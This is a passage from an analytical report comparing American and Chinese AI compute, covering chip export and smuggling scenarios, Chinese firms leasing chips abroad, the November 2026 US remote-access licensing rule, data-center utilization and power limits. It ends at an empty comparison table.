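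The model expects American designers to produce 6.89 million B300e and Chinese designers 167,000. The United States receives 75% of the American chips that don't go to China, and its partners receive the rest:

US lead = 75% × American chips left for other countries ÷ (Chinese chips + American chips that reach China)

With no exports or smuggling, the lead is 0.75 × 6.89 million ÷ 167,000, or 31 to 1. The other results depend on whether Nvidia can make extra chips for China or has to take them from other customers.

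| Scenario for 2026 | American chips reaching China (B300e) | US lead with extra supply | US lead with fixed supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| No exports, 4% of chips smuggled | 0.28 million | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.13 million | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.95 million | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| All American designers sell on that scale | 3.10 million | 1.6 | 0.9 (China ahead) |

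In the model, China's own production is so small that smuggling 4% of American chips into the country cuts the lead by more than half.

IFP's counts use TPP, so these ratios don't match ones in 8-bit H100e.

Sales on this scale did not happen. The January 2026 policy set the limit at about the level of the H200, and the B30A would have been nearly twice as powerful. Beijing also kept out most of the H200s. The year therefore came closest to IFP's scenario of no exports with some smuggling.

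A rough estimate for 2026, based on 8-bit performance, supports this. Nvidia's expected output of 23 million H100e implies about 37 million worldwide, of which the United States would receive about 29 million at its recent share of 78%. China would gain 1.1 to 1.3 million from its own chips, up to 100,000 from licensed H200s, and 480,000 from smuggling if it continued at the 2025 pace. The US gain would then be 15 to 17 times China's. Letting in the 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong would have reduced that to about 12 times, and sales up to the full cap of 890,000 would have reduced it to about 11 times.

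Forecasts of the effect of H200 exports also depended on estimates of Chinese production. IAPS calculated that sales at the cap of 890,000 H200s would raise China's processing power by more than 250% over its projected level for 2026. That implies a projected level of no more than about 350,000 H100e. The newer estimate for Chinese chips is 1.1 to 1.3 million H100e, and the same sales would add 70 to 80% to that.

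Both problems affected Grunewald's forecast for 2026. Grunewald expected China to acquire about 320,000 B300e, with 60% from legal H200s and 25% from Huawei. At Grunewald's speed ratio, the H200 share equals about 730,000 chips, at least seven times as many as probably arrived. Huawei's share equals about 300,000 H100e, roughly a third of Epoch AI's later estimate. These errors partly offset each other, so the total may still fall within the forecast's range of 150,000 to 600,000 B300e. Based on the figures above, China would gain about 450,000 to 500,000 B300e.

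Supporters of exports say that selling American chips to China takes customers away from Huawei and slows its growth. IFP replied that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand, and that Beijing would limit imports to protect its market. Beijing did limit them, but IFP had expected such restrictions to be brief or to ease once China ran short of chips. More than a year later, the restrictions were still keeping out most of the H200s despite the shortage.

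Exports can also reduce American compute. IFP argues in a later analysis that H200s for China use scarce memory, wafers and packaging that would otherwise go into chips for American customers. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong contain about 85 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, enough for 315,000 B300s. Neither country can use that memory while the H200s stay in storage.

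## Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad

Chinese companies also remotely use AI chips located in Southeast Asia, Japan and elsewhere. For years US export rules allowed this as long as a non-Chinese company owned the chips. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Since November 19, 2026, renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies outside the United States has required a license.

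### Renting, leasing and owning chips abroad

The simplest arrangement is to rent chips from a cloud company. The chips can even be in the United States. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, thinks Chinese companies probably rent there, but found much less information about this than about rentals in other countries. Tan suggests that they prefer other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily within its own borders. Nanos and colleagues add that a Chinese company can legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.

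Larger users often lease a whole cluster from a local operator, which buys and installs the chips and reserves them for one tenant. Tan describes contracts of five to seven years in Southeast Asia and concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips there. TechSpot calls leasing from foreign owners a central way for Chinese companies to use such chips within the rules. DeepSeek, however, had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the export bans and trained its model in China, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia*.

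Chinese companies can also own data centers abroad, but since November 2023 their suppliers have needed a license to send them advanced chips anywhere in the world. Some suppliers may have stopped applying for licenses in May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia may therefore have bought Blackwell chips without the required licenses (Quartz, 2026). The bureau issued guidance on May 31, 2026, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that the 2023 requirement had remained in force. It is unclear how many chips suppliers shipped in the intervening year, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. Any chips that reached these subsidiaries count toward China whether compute is counted by owner or by user, while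 leased chips count toward China only when it is counted by user.

### Documented deals

The largest reported lease is ByteDance's. In March 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian operator, to install about 500 Nvidia systems in Malaysia. With 72 B200s each, the systems would hold roughly 36,000 in total and probably cost more than $2.5 billion altogether. Aolani had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Aolani's existing hardware was worth only about $100 million, enough to buy 2,000 to 4,000 H100s at $25,000 to $50,000 each, including a share of the server cost. The new cluster would cost 25 times as much. Nvidia did not object to the deal, which complied with the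 export rules at the time.

| Tenant | Location | Chips | H100e | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 91,000 | Planned (March 2026) |
| ByteDance | Indonesia | over 7,000 B200s | 16,000 | Under consideration (March 2026) |
| Tencent | Japan | 15,000 B200s | 34,000 | $1.2 billion contract (December 2025) |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 5,000 | In use (November 2025) |
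| Moonshot AI | Indonesia | unknown number of Blackwells | – | $150 million deal, scrapped (November 2026) |

Moonshot AI, one of China's leading AI companies, develops the Kimi models. The Information reported that the company got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centers outside China, and that these data centers were vital to training its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026 (summarized in Parekh, *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, 2026).

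The four deals with chip counts and Aolani's older H100s add up to about 150,000 H100e. More than two thirds of that was still planned or under consideration when journalists reported it. ChinaTalk's totals imply that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100e abroad, roughly a third of all the compute they can use. The public deals account for at most 15% of that 1 million.

Nvidia found about 86,000 chips at the sites of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting other chips to China. If the chips Nvidia found are the same mix of models as the missing chips, they equal about 190,000 H100e. If Chinese tenants use all of them, counting them would more than double the documented total.

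### Estimating rented capacity

An analyst who knows the value of a contract can estimate the number of chips:

Rented chips = contract value ÷ (price per chip-hour × hours in the contract)

Tencent's contract works out to $80,000 per chip, or about $3.04 an hour if it lasts three years and $1.83 if it lasts five. At $3 an hour, Moonshot's $150 million deal would rent about 5,700 Blackwells for one year but only 1,140 for five years.

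If the contract is secret, the analyst can start from the site:

Rented H100e = site's power in megawatts × H100e per megawatt × share used by Chinese companies

At the server power ratings used earlier, 100 megawatts is enough for 78,000 to 120,000 H100e, depending on the chips. If Chinese tenants use 30% to 80% of the site, that gives them access to 23,000 to 96,000 H100e.

Reports about tenants can narrow down that share, but they often describe capacity that does not exist yet. Comparing costs shows whether a reported deal is plausible. ByteDance's Malaysian cluster would cost about $27,000 per H100e, close to the $31,000 that Epoch AI's figures imply for CoreWeave's site in Norway. The reported number of chips therefore fits the budget, but the comparison does not show that Aolani has installed them.

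Rented capacity is the least certain part of China's total because no physical evidence identifies the user. The supply of memory limits how many chips Huawei can make, and smuggled servers leave traces in trade statistics and court cases. Leased chips, by contrast, pass through customs legally and run in ordinary data centers under a foreign owner's name, and satellite images don't show who rents them. SemiAnalysis looks for smuggling by comparing chip shipments with known data centers, but this method can't detect leasing because leased chips are accounted for. Tenants can also change or rent through a reseller, and if the operator and the reseller both report the same chips, an analyst may count them twice.

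### The two license requirements of November 2026

The November rule treats remote access more like a physical shipment. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule, published as the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), contains two separate license requirements, one based on who the data center's customers are and the other on which country it is in.

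The customer requirement applies worldwide. A supplier needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the site will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. Customers from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo also count. The requirement covers indirect access, such as renting through an intermediary. Officials review applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that shoppers and social media users see.

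An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832, or about 758 chips. These would fill 95 eight-chip servers and draw roughly a megawatt. Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 760 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 510 |

The B300 reaches the threshold at fewer H100e because TPP includes its faster 4-bit arithmetic. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells would be at about seven times the threshold, and ByteDance's planned cluster would be at more than a hundred times. Even Aolani's older H100s are probably above it.

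Morrison Foerster says the threshold also applies to "linked data centers," sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. This makes it hard to avoid the rule by splitting up a training cluster. ByteDance would have to spread its 36,000 B200s over more than 100 unconnected sites, but chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly. The work of running finished models is easier to divide, as long as the sites don't balance it between them.

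It is less clear how the threshold applies to a site with several Chinese customers. Ten companies that each rent 100 H100s would exceed it together but not separately. The bureau's explanation refers to access for "an entity" headquartered in China, while Morrison Foerster describes compute for "companies" there. The firm advises operators to consider separating their Chinese customers from the rest, and suggests that the industry comment on the threshold and on how to add up capacity.

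Under the country requirement, advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a license, even if the data center has no Chinese customers. The bureau chose these countries because it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. A draft also listed Norway and South Africa, according to *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* ("US government moves to stop Chinese companies' workaround use of AI chips abroad"; Hwang, 2026). Companies headquartered in the United States do not need this license if monthly reports cover the shipments (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

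Applying both requirements to six examples shows how they differ:

| Data center | Customer requirement | Country requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia, only Malaysian customers | No | Yes |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia, 36,000 B200s for ByteDance | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese company in Japan, 15,000 B200s for Tencent | Yes | No |
| American company in Malaysia, 500 H100s for a Chinese startup | No | No, with monthly reports |
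| American company in Malaysia, 5,000 H100s for a Chinese developer | Yes | No, with monthly reports |
| Any company in Texas, 5,000 H100s for a Chinese developer | No | No |

Press accounts often merge the customer and country requirements. Parekh, for example, writes that the rule requires licenses for data centers that are in the five countries and host advanced chips for Chinese users. That description leaves out Tencent's lease in Japan, which needs a license because of the customer, and the Malaysian data center with only local customers, which needs one because of its location. It can also lead readers to think that American cloud companies are exempt from both requirements, when they are exempt only from the country requirement.

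### Existing services and open questions

An operator whose data center served Chinese companies above the threshold before the rule took effect has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Chinese companies could therefore still be using most of their rented capacity in early December, and a count by user for that date should include it. An operator that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions," which is a weaker threat if it doesn't plan to buy more American chips.

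The customer requirement also applies if a data center changes its use after the chips arrive. If an operator bought 5,000 H100s for Malaysian customers and then leased them to a Chinese developer, it would need a license at that point. Morrison Foerster says that the rule still applies to covered chips when a manufacturer builds them into a foreign-made server, however small their share of the server's value.

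The rule's treatment of past deployments is more controversial. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about their legal status "significant but contestable." Operators built many of these data centers while the bureau's published position was that remote access was not an export.

The recommender exemption could also be hard to apply. ByteDance runs recommender systems and trains language models, and the same chips can do both, so an inspector would have to check what work the chips were doing, not just who was renting them. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and the bureau may still revise it.

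Data centers inside the United States remain open to Chinese customers because moving chips between two American sites is not an export. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign sites would encourage Chinese companies to rent American ones. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by letting the bureau treat remote access as an export. The bureau would first have to write rules, and the act would allow civil and criminal penalties for cloud companies that break them.

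The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending in early December. A 2024 version passed the House but stalled in the Senate. The headline *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) is misleading because the House vote alone did not extend any controls.

### Early effects on deals

Some companies are already pulling back. Moonshot dropped its Indonesian deal before the end of November. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Supermicro have told customers in four Southeast Asian countries that they can't ship servers already on order. According to the same reports, some operators that lease to Chinese companies want to sell their Nvidia hardware, and lenders have paused financing for such projects.

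These reports don't show how much capacity Chinese companies have lost. A canceled order reduces their future capacity, while the sale of chips they lease could reduce their current capacity. If an American company bought those chips, they would move from China's total to the American total in a count by user. The halt in shipments may also reflect worries about smuggling, since US scrutiny of Nvidia's sales in the region was already increasing.

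Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the rule to reduce demand for AI compute in existing and new data centers in Southeast Asia, with Malaysia hit hardest. Malaysia's government is considering a law to oversee data centers and their use of high-performance chips, according to *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* ("US takes aim at Southeast Asian data centers") (Park, 2026). The US bureau has also threatened import restrictions and stricter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

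### The case for and against the rule

Supporters argue that it makes little sense to ban the sale of a chip to a company while letting that company rent it. Mike Lawler, the congressman who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, has called cloud rental the "weakest link" in US export controls. Moonshot's experience shows that a developer can train an advanced model on rented chips as well as on its own. Supporters also say that American developers invest billions in their models and should not have to compete with Chinese models trained on American chips.

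Tan also argues that Beijing has less reason to make concessions for the right to buy H200s if Chinese companies can rent the faster Blackwells in Malaysia, and that blocking such rentals would make the H200 licenses more valuable in negotiations.

Opponents say the rule will reduce American companies' sales and push customers toward Chinese chips. Nvidia argues that broad access to American chips keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Data center operators might also prefer Chinese chips if American ones require costly checks on every customer. But neither effect is likely to be large soon. Huawei can't meet demand even in China, and as long as Nvidia's chips are scarce, an operator that loses a Chinese tenant can probably find a replacement. The risk will grow if Chinese companies start exporting chips in large numbers.

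Enforcement may be a bigger problem. Chinese users can use shell companies to hide their identity, disguise their location or divide their work among several providers. Parekh lists leasing through proxies among the options Chinese developers still have. The US Government Accountability Office found that the bureau was already short of resources for enforcing its controls on hardware. Much of the checking will therefore fall to cloud companies, which generally say they do not monitor what customers run.

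Tan, who wrote six months before the rule, also questioned the timing. The United States can cut off cloud access abruptly only once, so it might be better to save that measure for a more dangerous moment. China could also retaliate. When Washington extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths. China controls 93% of the world's production of magnets, which American weapons makers need. US intelligence agencies could lose information, because they can legally collect data on foreign customers from American cloud companies. The intelligence argument applies less to leases from companies like Aolani.

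Another objection is that many rentals are small. Tan notes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one. But ByteDance's planned cluster is about 16 times as large, and the threshold exempts only rentals much smaller than INF Tech's. The rule's effect on large developers will depend mostly on how many licenses the bureau grants and whether it can identify the real users.

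### Chinese models on American-owned chips

Chinese developers publish the parameters of many of their models, so other companies can download and run them. American companies such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks run these open-weight models on American chips and charge customers for the answers. At least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). Parekh notes that Chinese models led in the amount of text processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers with many models.

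These chips are hard to classify in the count by user, which assigns chips to the organization that runs the model. Suppose a Brazilian bank uses Kimi K3. If Moonshot runs the model on chips it rents in Malaysia, those chips count toward China. If an American company runs the same model for the same bank in Texas, its chips count toward the United States.

The chips in Texas could arguably count toward China's compute. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick point out that American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread and earns money for their developers. For example, companies that serve Moonshot's Kimi K3 and have more than $20 million in annual sales must negotiate terms with Moonshot.

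When an American company runs a Moonshot model on chips in Texas, Moonshot can't use those chips to train its next model, and the American company can switch them to a different model whenever it likes. Counting compute by the model's nationality would also be impractical, since a server can switch between Chinese and American models within a day. If Moonshot spends the license fees it earns on renting chips, those chips will count toward China.

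## How much of the installed capacity can be used

H100e totals add up what chips can do at their rated speed, but no data center gets that much work out of them. Some chips have no customer, some sit idle during repairs, and busy ones spend part of their time waiting for data. These losses multiply:

Useful compute = rated compute × share of chips with work × share of time without interruptions × share of rated speed achieved

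The losses change the ratio between two countries only if they are larger in one than in the other. American chips run below their full rating too, so applying a utilization of 30% to China's total alone would overstate the American lead, turning 7:1 into 23:1.

### Speed, failures and software

H100s reach 700 to 750 TFLOPS in tests of plain 16-bit multiplication, about 70 to 75% of their rated speed, according to Blablová and Rahman. They put Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 80%, which would make it the more efficient chip. They based that figure on a DeepSeek test in which the 910C had 60% of an H100's performance, and took 60% of the H100's rated speed. Using the speed that H100s actually reach gives 420 to 450 TFLOPS, or 56 to 60% of the 910C's rating. Tom's Hardware says the DeepSeek test measured inference (running a finished model), so it is weak evidence for either estimate of the 910C's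 speed at plain multiplication.

Training loses more, because chips have to exchange results throughout the run. Engineers measure how much capacity is used with model FLOPs utilization, the share of rated speed that goes into the model's own calculations. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes further training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro model on 910Cs. Utilization started at 11.67%, and communication between chips took up 52.2% of the time the chips spent running operations, mostly to combine partial results and pass data from one stage of the model to the next. The team reorganized the work and rewrote the slowest routines, raising utilization to 34.22% on the same hardware.

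Failures also waste time, because one broken machine can hold up thousands of others. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) assumes that a large Ascend cluster makes progress for 40 to 75% of the time during a training run. At 30% utilization during that time, the cluster would deliver 12 to 22% of its rated compute over the whole run. The 40 to 75% range is an assumption because Chinese operators publish little about failures. Huawei says it has cut daily training failures by 70%, but it doesn't say how many there were before.

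Better software can also raise a chip's output within weeks. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tracked how fast different chips ran V4-Pro after its release in April 2026. Nvidia's B200 went from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt in six weeks. AMD's MI355X improved more than 100-fold in its first month, but it had started out too slow for any real service. A test of two chips in the week a model comes out may therefore mostly compare their software.

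Opinions differ on how mature Huawei's software is. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman described it as bug-prone and poorly documented. Fifteen months later, Shan and Patel (2026) called it mature in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. A July 2026 field study, *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, found that the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for running models, had only some of the Nvidia version's features. These accounts are consistent if the software works well for DeepSeek, whose engineers write much of it themselves, and less well for a company that needs a ready-made tool.

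### Linking weaker chips: the CloudMatrix 384

Huawei makes up for slow chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs so closely that they can work as one machine. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares it with Nvidia's counterpart, the GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 Blackwell chips.

| | CloudMatrix 384 relative to GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|
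| Number of chips | 5.3 times |
| 16-bit speed | about 1.7 times |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 times |
| Power | 4.1 times |
| Power per unit of speed | 2.5 times |

Each 910C is about a third as fast as a Blackwell, but the system has five times as many chips, which more than makes up for it. The system fills 16 racks, four of which hold network switches. Copper cables can't carry fast signals across that many racks, so Huawei uses 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light and back. These add to the cost and power draw. The links are also slower than Nvidia's, with less than half the bandwidth by Blablová and Rahman's estimate.

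Newer Chinese chips are closer to Nvidia's in energy efficiency. Cunningham estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as Nvidia's GB300, while the older Ascend 910C uses about three times as much as the GB300. These are modeled figures for inference and don't apply to training.

### One large site or many small ones

Training favors large sites, where chips can exchange results quickly. Inference is easier to spread across sites because each can run its own copy of the model.

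China has sites large enough for some major training runs. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham infers from their memory size that they were similar to Huawei's 910B. If so, the cluster had about 19,000 H100e, less than a quarter of the capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger. Cunningham estimates that the run took about 33 days. LongCat performs below the leading models, and Meituan has not disclosed how efficiently the cluster ran.

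Training a model on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take 50,000 Ascend 950DTs about 49 days, or 33 to 146 days depending on utilization and failures. The same number of GB300s could theoretically do it in about five days. The final training run may account for a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model. Smaller sites can run many of the experiments, but developers can't easily combine them into one cluster for the final run, especially when the chips come from different companies and use different software.

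### DeepSeek's V4 models on Ascend chips

Huawei chips certainly serve DeepSeek's V4 models to customers. Shan and colleagues report that the chips have handled part of the traffic since V4's release, when only Huawei's and Nvidia's software ran the model properly. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that in December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run a newer version, V4.1 Flash, on Ascend 950s, which were already handling substantial traffic. Neither source gives Huawei's share of DeepSeek's total traffic.

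DeepSeek's performance figures come from a two-hour sample. Answers typically began after 277 milliseconds and continued at about 138 tokens per second. This is the speed of one conversation, and a card can serve many at once, but the headline of 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) ("DeepSeek open-sources inference code for Huawei Ascend") calls it the output of one card. The article also gives two speeds for reading prompts, 26,030 and 929,600 tokens per second per card. The lower speed measures how fast the chip reads new text, while the higher one also counts the 97.2% of prompt tokens that the system had already processed and stored.

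Much less is known about training. Huawei said DeepSeek used its chips for part of V4's training, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips* (2026). That could mean pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, or the lighter post-training that follows. The Standard (2026) reported that DeepSeek did not disclose which processors it used. An unnamed senior US official has said DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips.

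Two other pieces of evidence are easy to misread. V4's technical report describes a method for dividing the model among chips, which DeepSeek verified on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware (EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026)), but verifying a method is much less work than training a model with it. The Shenzhen institute did train all of V4-Pro's parameters on 910Cs, but it started from DeepSeek's finished model.

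No public evidence shows that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on them (TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

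Liang also told them that four Huawei chips were worth about one of Nvidia's. Cunningham finds this reasonable for inference but not for training. In the model, one GB300 is worth about three Ascend 950DTs for inference and eight to ten for training. By 8-bit rating, a GB300 equals five 950DTs, so a comparison in H100e understates these Huawei chips' inference performance and overstates their training performance.

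### Idle data centers in China

Chinese commentators often say that the country's AI data centers are 30% or 37% utilized. The two figures measure different things.

The 30% comes partly from Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud, who multiplies rated capacity by 0.6 because chips run below their rated speed, as they do everywhere, and by 0.5 because customers don't fully load them. On his numbers, about half of the capacity is idle. 虎嗅网's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) ("Beware the compute bubble") concludes that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on compute goes to idle capacity, but that figure also counts the speed lost by chips that are working.

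In 2025 Chinese data centers supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours (one accelerator available for one hour) and customers used 1.4 billion, or 37%, according to a government research institute. That supply equals only about 434,000 accelerators available all year, and China had millions. The 37% figure probably covers less than a quarter of them, so it can't be applied to the national total.

Another common figure, that 80% of Chinese data centers may be idle, comes from a JPMorgan report and includes ordinary data centers. 虎嗅网's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) ("China's compute glut is a false problem") lists five meanings of utilization, from the share of racks that contain equipment to the share of compute in commercial use. Mixing them also distorts comparisons with the United States. *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026) ("Making 500 AI computing centers useful and profitable") contrasts China's 37% with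 a vacancy rate of 1% in North America, but vacancy measures unrented space, and a fully rented building can still have idle chips.

China's idle capacity is concentrated in its less useful chips. More than half of the country's 500 or so AI data centers stand empty, but Alibaba's chief executive says that almost none of the company's cards are idle (虎嗅网's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), "500 AI computing centers nationwide"). 郭 reports that data centers with Nvidia or Ascend chips have more customers than they can serve, while most of those with smaller brands are idle. By ChinaTalk's count, the smaller Chinese brands have sold about 205,000 H100e, or 11% of the compute in China. If all of that compute were idle, the American lead would rise only from 7:1 to about 8:1.

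Location also limits how much of China's compute can be used. Western China has 33% of the country's AI compute but only 11% of the demand, because local governments built data centers where power was cheap or to meet investment targets. Signals from some regions take 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, which is too slow for uses such as self-driving cars. The delay matters little for training, but many of these sites have too few chips or the wrong kind for that work. Better management can raise utilization. *Economic Daily* (2026), a state newspaper, describes a project that raised its utilization to over 80% after the supplier's engineers tuned the system on site.

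### When electricity sets the limit

A data center needs both chips and power, and whichever is scarcer sets the limit:

Running compute = the smaller of (H100e delivered) and (megawatts available × H100e per megawatt)

In China, chips are scarcer than electricity, so more electricity would let the country run few additional chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws about 0.55 megawatts and provides about 307 H100e, or about 560 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, Huawei's entire 2026 output of 880,000 H100e would need about 1.6 gigawatts. The city of Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia alone had about 1.2 gigawatts of data centers online in 2025.

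China's electricity supply is still an advantage. Patel and colleagues note that since 2011 China has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid. This lets Huawei sell systems that use 2.5 times as much power for the same speed, which would be a serious handicap where power is scarce. Abundant power also makes it easier to keep old chips running. But *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published in an Australian think tank's The Strategist, points out that a large national power supply does not guarantee a usable computing network.

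Figures for planned power can also be misleading. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that Ulanqab's capacity has grown from 1.2 to 12.5 gigawatts, but the second figure includes unbuilt data centers.

In the United States, power is more often the limit. If the roughly 29 million H100e the country would gain in 2026 were all B300s, they would need about 24 gigawatts, 15 times as much as Huawei's output would need. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power. There is no public count of American chips waiting for power. Of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, 4 to 8 million were not yet running, but much of that was due to normal shipping and installation time.

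A power shortage would have to be severe to close the gap. If a quarter of the chips that the United States gained in 2026 had no power, its gain would still be about 12 or 13 times China's, instead of 15 to 17 times. China's electricity supply would matter more if its factories could make many more chips while American construction stalled.

### One ratio, two sets of assumptions

Suppose the United States has received 7 million H100e and China 1 million. The table applies two sets of invented but plausible assumptions to the same chips. In the first, both countries are training models, and China has many idle chips and frequent failures. In the second, both are serving models, Chinese data centers are busy, and the United States is short of power.

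| | Training: US | Training: China | Serving: US | Serving: China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered (H100e) | 7,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 7,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share with power | 95% | 95% | 75% | 95% |
| Share of those with work | 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Share of time without interruptions | 90% | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Share of rated speed achieved | 40% | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Useful compute (H100e) | 2,150,000 | 86,000 | 1,490,000 | 270,000 |
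| US lead | 25:1 | – | 5.5:1 | – |

The lead of 7:1 becomes 25:1 in the first case and 5.5:1 in the second. In the first case, idle chips multiply the lead by 1.8, interruptions by 1.5, and lower speed by 1.3. The assumption that half of China's compute is idle is probably too pessimistic, since the large companies report full use. If 80% of it were in use, the lead in training would be about 16:1. The power adjustment doesn't apply to estimates that start from installed capacity, because installed chips already have power.

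### Does total compute decide who leads?

Alperovitch and Anthropic treat compute as the most important input. Blablová and Rahman accept that Chinese developers can train leading models on weaker hardware, but expect the extra cost to hold China back considerably until at least 2030.

Others think China can compete with less. *Economic Daily* describes a contest that moves from scale in its first half to efficiency and software in its second. 虎嗅网's article on the supposed glut argues that most companies need to run and adapt models, not train them from scratch, so the cost of inference will decide which models businesses can afford. Cunningham expects that export controls will raise Chinese developers' costs and shape their designs, but will matter less and less to whether they can build the models. Jensen Huang raised a related worry about deployment when he said it would be "a horrible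 outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek's models came out on Huawei chips first.

Efficient methods can greatly reduce the compute a model needs. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses an average of 48 billion for each token, which cuts the arithmetic in training by a factor of 33. DeepSeek reuses stored results, which lets each chip handle 36 times as much prompt text. People who emphasize compute can reply that American developers can use the same methods on far more chips. Finding new methods also requires compute for experiments.

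Two kinds of evidence could help separate the two views. The first is how the gap in ability between American and Chinese models changes now that the United States is adding compute so much faster. The gap should widen over the next few years if total compute largely decides who leads, and stay about the same or shrink if efficiency can compensate. The second is how much compute each side uses to train equally capable models at the same time. Comparing a new Chinese model with an older American one would not settle this, because the compute needed to reach a given ability falls every year. Cunningham's estimate for Kimi K3, about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, can't settle it either, because Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used and Cunningham used LongCat's figure instead.

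The best evidence on deployment would be whether Chinese companies have to turn customers away. *Economic Daily* reports that one leading developer suspended new subscriptions because it was nearly out of computing capacity. If such suspensions become common while American services keep growing, that would support the view that total compute matters most. It would count against that view if Chinese companies can meet demand at home and win customers abroad with far fewer chips.

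All of these tests are harder to interpret if a Chinese model's abilities depend on American models or foreign chips. The White House has accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an industrial scale. If a Chinese developer matched an American model by training on that model's answers, the result would not show that China could have done the same with its own methods and chips. Similarly, Chinese models trained on rented or smuggled Nvidia chips show what developers can do with more compute than China's own factories provide.

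## Putting the counts side by side

Most published counts can't be compared directly because their dates and units differ. Pilz and Khan's *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (December 2026), a study for the think tank IFP, avoids this problem by projecting several counts, all for the end of 2026.

| Comparison | US to China |
|---|---|
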